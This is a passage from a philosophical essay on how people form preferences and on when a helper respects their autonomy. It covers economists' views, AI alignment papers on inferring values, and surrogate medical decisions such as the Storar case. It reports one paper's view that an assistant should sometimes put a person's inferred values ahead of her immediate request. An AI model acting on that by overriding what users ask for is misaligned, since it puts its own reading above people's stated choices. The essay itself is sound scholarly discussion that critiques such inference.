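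Hargreaves Heap defends a similar view. As Dold and Lewis explain, he thinks economists should focus less on satisfying preferences and more on the conditions in which people form them. People should feel that they "own" their actions because they have had the resources to reflect on what to prefer. In his account, someone without a ready preference lists reasons for each option and picks one once it has enough reasons in its favour. The wording of a question can change the person's choice by bringing different reasons to mind, so a helper should make sure the person considers reasons beyond those the question suggests.

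Dold and Lewis add the economist James Buchanan's example of a repentant smoker who makes a rule against smoking. If he keeps to it, he gradually becomes someone who doesn't want to smoke. He doesn't have a non-smoker's preferences when he makes the rule, but a friend who stops offering him cigarettes respects his attempt to acquire those preferences.

An essay published by Liberty Fund (2024) argues that preferences come from a person's continuing decisions about which to keep, revise or discard, and that we should respect those decisions as well as the preferences. Nobody can avoid such decisions entirely because, as *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2017) points out, each of us has more desires than a finite life has room for.

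Even though the mother had no preference, she loses something if somebody else picks the name, because she will be using it for years and other people will treat it as her choice. Less is at stake with a dessert. If the guest says "you choose", the host respects him by choosing, because he has used his authority to hand the decision to her. If she insisted that he make up his own mind, she would be ignoring his decision to let her choose.

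A more serious objection is that other people always influence what someone comes to prefer. Dold and Lewis cite an experiment in which people cooperated more in a game when the experimenters called it the "Community Game" than when they called it the "Wall Street Game". Hargreaves Heap accepts that a society's institutions also shape what its members want, so that choosing an institution partly means choosing "what preferences to have". Leaving people to make up their own minds could then fail to respect their autonomy, if whoever arranges the situation has already determined what they will decide.

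This depends on how much the arrangement leaves open. If the guest would take the back dessert on learning that the front one was stale, his reasons can still change what he does. If nothing he could learn or think would change it, the host has effectively made the decision for him. She can't remove her influence, but she can tell him about it and give him time to think again. Dold and Lewis also argue that, besides autonomy, people need competence, meaning the ability to act effectively, and good relationships with others. A teacher who explains how to compare two pensions may give her student more control over his life than someone who just hands him the forms.

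Hargreaves Heap sometimes asks for too much, as when he writes that owning our preferences "requires that we know why we have them". If people know as little about their own reasons as the choice blindness experiments suggest, hardly anyone may own a preference by his standard. It would be more reasonable to require that they had a fair chance to reflect. If the mother can't explain why she named her baby Rose, the registrar should still record the name.

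### Values behind preferences

A person with no ranking may still have values that a helper could consult. Thoma uses this idea to defend an economics that defers to people's own view of their interests. She agrees with Sugden that people who choose inconsistently needn't have consistent latent preferences. What they would prefer in better circumstances is no substitute, because it may not reflect how they see their interests now.

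Thoma relies on desires about features of the options. A customer may want her snacks to be healthy, cheap and tasty, and combine these desires into a ranking only when she has to choose. Rizzo and Whitman argue that if people construct their preferences in this way, economists have no standard for calling a choice a mistake. Thoma replies that these desires can provide the standard. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth makes a mistake if she wrongly thinks the mince pies contain meat and so picks a snack that satisfies her desires less well.

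Since Thoma is willing to leave some options unranked, she thinks Sugden did not need to give up on ranking the options themselves. But she admits that her approach permits some paternalism about means. If we defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, it is unclear why we shouldn't also defer when they are wrong about how to get it. In the mince pie case, a helper can avoid the problem by telling the customer what is in the pies and leaving the choice to her.

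*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also argues that people build their preferences from values and reasons. A preference shows only that someone ranks one option above another, while a value such as honesty or health helps explain why, and so what she might want in a new situation. On the paper's account, a person making a decision judges the options by each of her values separately, combines these judgements as far as she can, and then acts. Sometimes she can't combine them, as may happen when she has to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and emigrating to a country that offers security but no political freedom.

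On this view, preferences are mainly evidence. When companies train chatbots, they ask people to compare answers, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that these comparisons "serve as data" about standards such as harmlessness. The people comparing answers usually aren't saying what they want for themselves. A host could treat her guest's choices similarly. If he takes cake on Monday, she learns something about his taste for sweet things, but he hasn't asked for cake on Tuesday.

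Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that a good assistant should understand a person's values and sometimes put them ahead of an immediate request. When the person faces a choice like the one about emigrating, the assistant should help her understand it without pretending to know which option is better. She then keeps her authority over the question her values leave open.

But values may be open to the same doubts as preferences. Values seem to last longer, and knowing them can rule out many options. Yet the would-be emigrant has clear values and still no preference. If a helper claims that her "deeper values" favour staying, he has to supply the missing comparison between freedom and security himself.

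Values are also hard to infer, since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people sensibly use their limited time and attention. A hasty choice would then be weaker evidence of someone's values than one she had thought about for a week. This is more principled than a list of known biases, but it is still an assumption about how people go wrong.

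Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this danger in *Full-Stack Alignment*, warning that a machine trying to infer people's true values without principled limits "may project arbitrary interpretations onto user behavior". They want researchers to define more precisely what counts as a value, so that a machine doesn't mistake an addiction or a slogan for one. For example, if a user says he wants to live healthily, the machine could ask whether he cares about enjoying exercise or about his test results.

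Klingefjord and others developed a method in which a language model interviews people about difficult cases. One case was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted it to tell her not to have one, because of what the Bible says. After reflecting, they raised considerations such as whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

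These participants' approval of the process doesn't tell us whether they found the values behind their first answers or formed new ones during the interview. Edelman and colleagues themselves worry that when people state their values in long conversations with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell what they would have said unprompted from what they merely accepted. The interviewers' idea of a value also matters. A participant who thinks scripture settles the question might feel that the interviewers had translated her view into something milder.

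Moving from preferences to values therefore reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it. The reply about authority applies here too. If the interview helped someone decide what she cares about, and she was free to reject the interviewer's suggestions, then she now cares about it. But whoever uses her answers shouldn't claim that she held those values all along.

### People who can never be asked

All of this is easiest to apply when a person can answer. If a patient is unconscious but likely to wake, her doctors can often choose a treatment that leaves the main decision for her. If she won't wake, they can look for a decision she made earlier. She may have appointed her brother to decide for her without ever thinking about life support. She then used her authority without forming any preference about the treatment, and the doctors respect her by listening to him, even if he doesn't know what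 she would have wanted.

If she appointed nobody and never considered the question, she never used her authority, and nobody can use it on her behalf. Substituted judgement may still lead her family to a decision that suits her values, but the decision would be theirs.

John Storar, the man with a profound intellectual disability whose mother wanted his transfusions stopped, could never have made that decision himself. Nobody could persuade him with reasons or obtain his informed consent, and he had no considered view of his own desires. His carers could give him more choice over things he understood, perhaps his food or company, but they couldn't learn from those choices whether to continue the transfusions. They had to judge what would be good for him, including how much the treatment distressed him, and take responsibility for that judgment.
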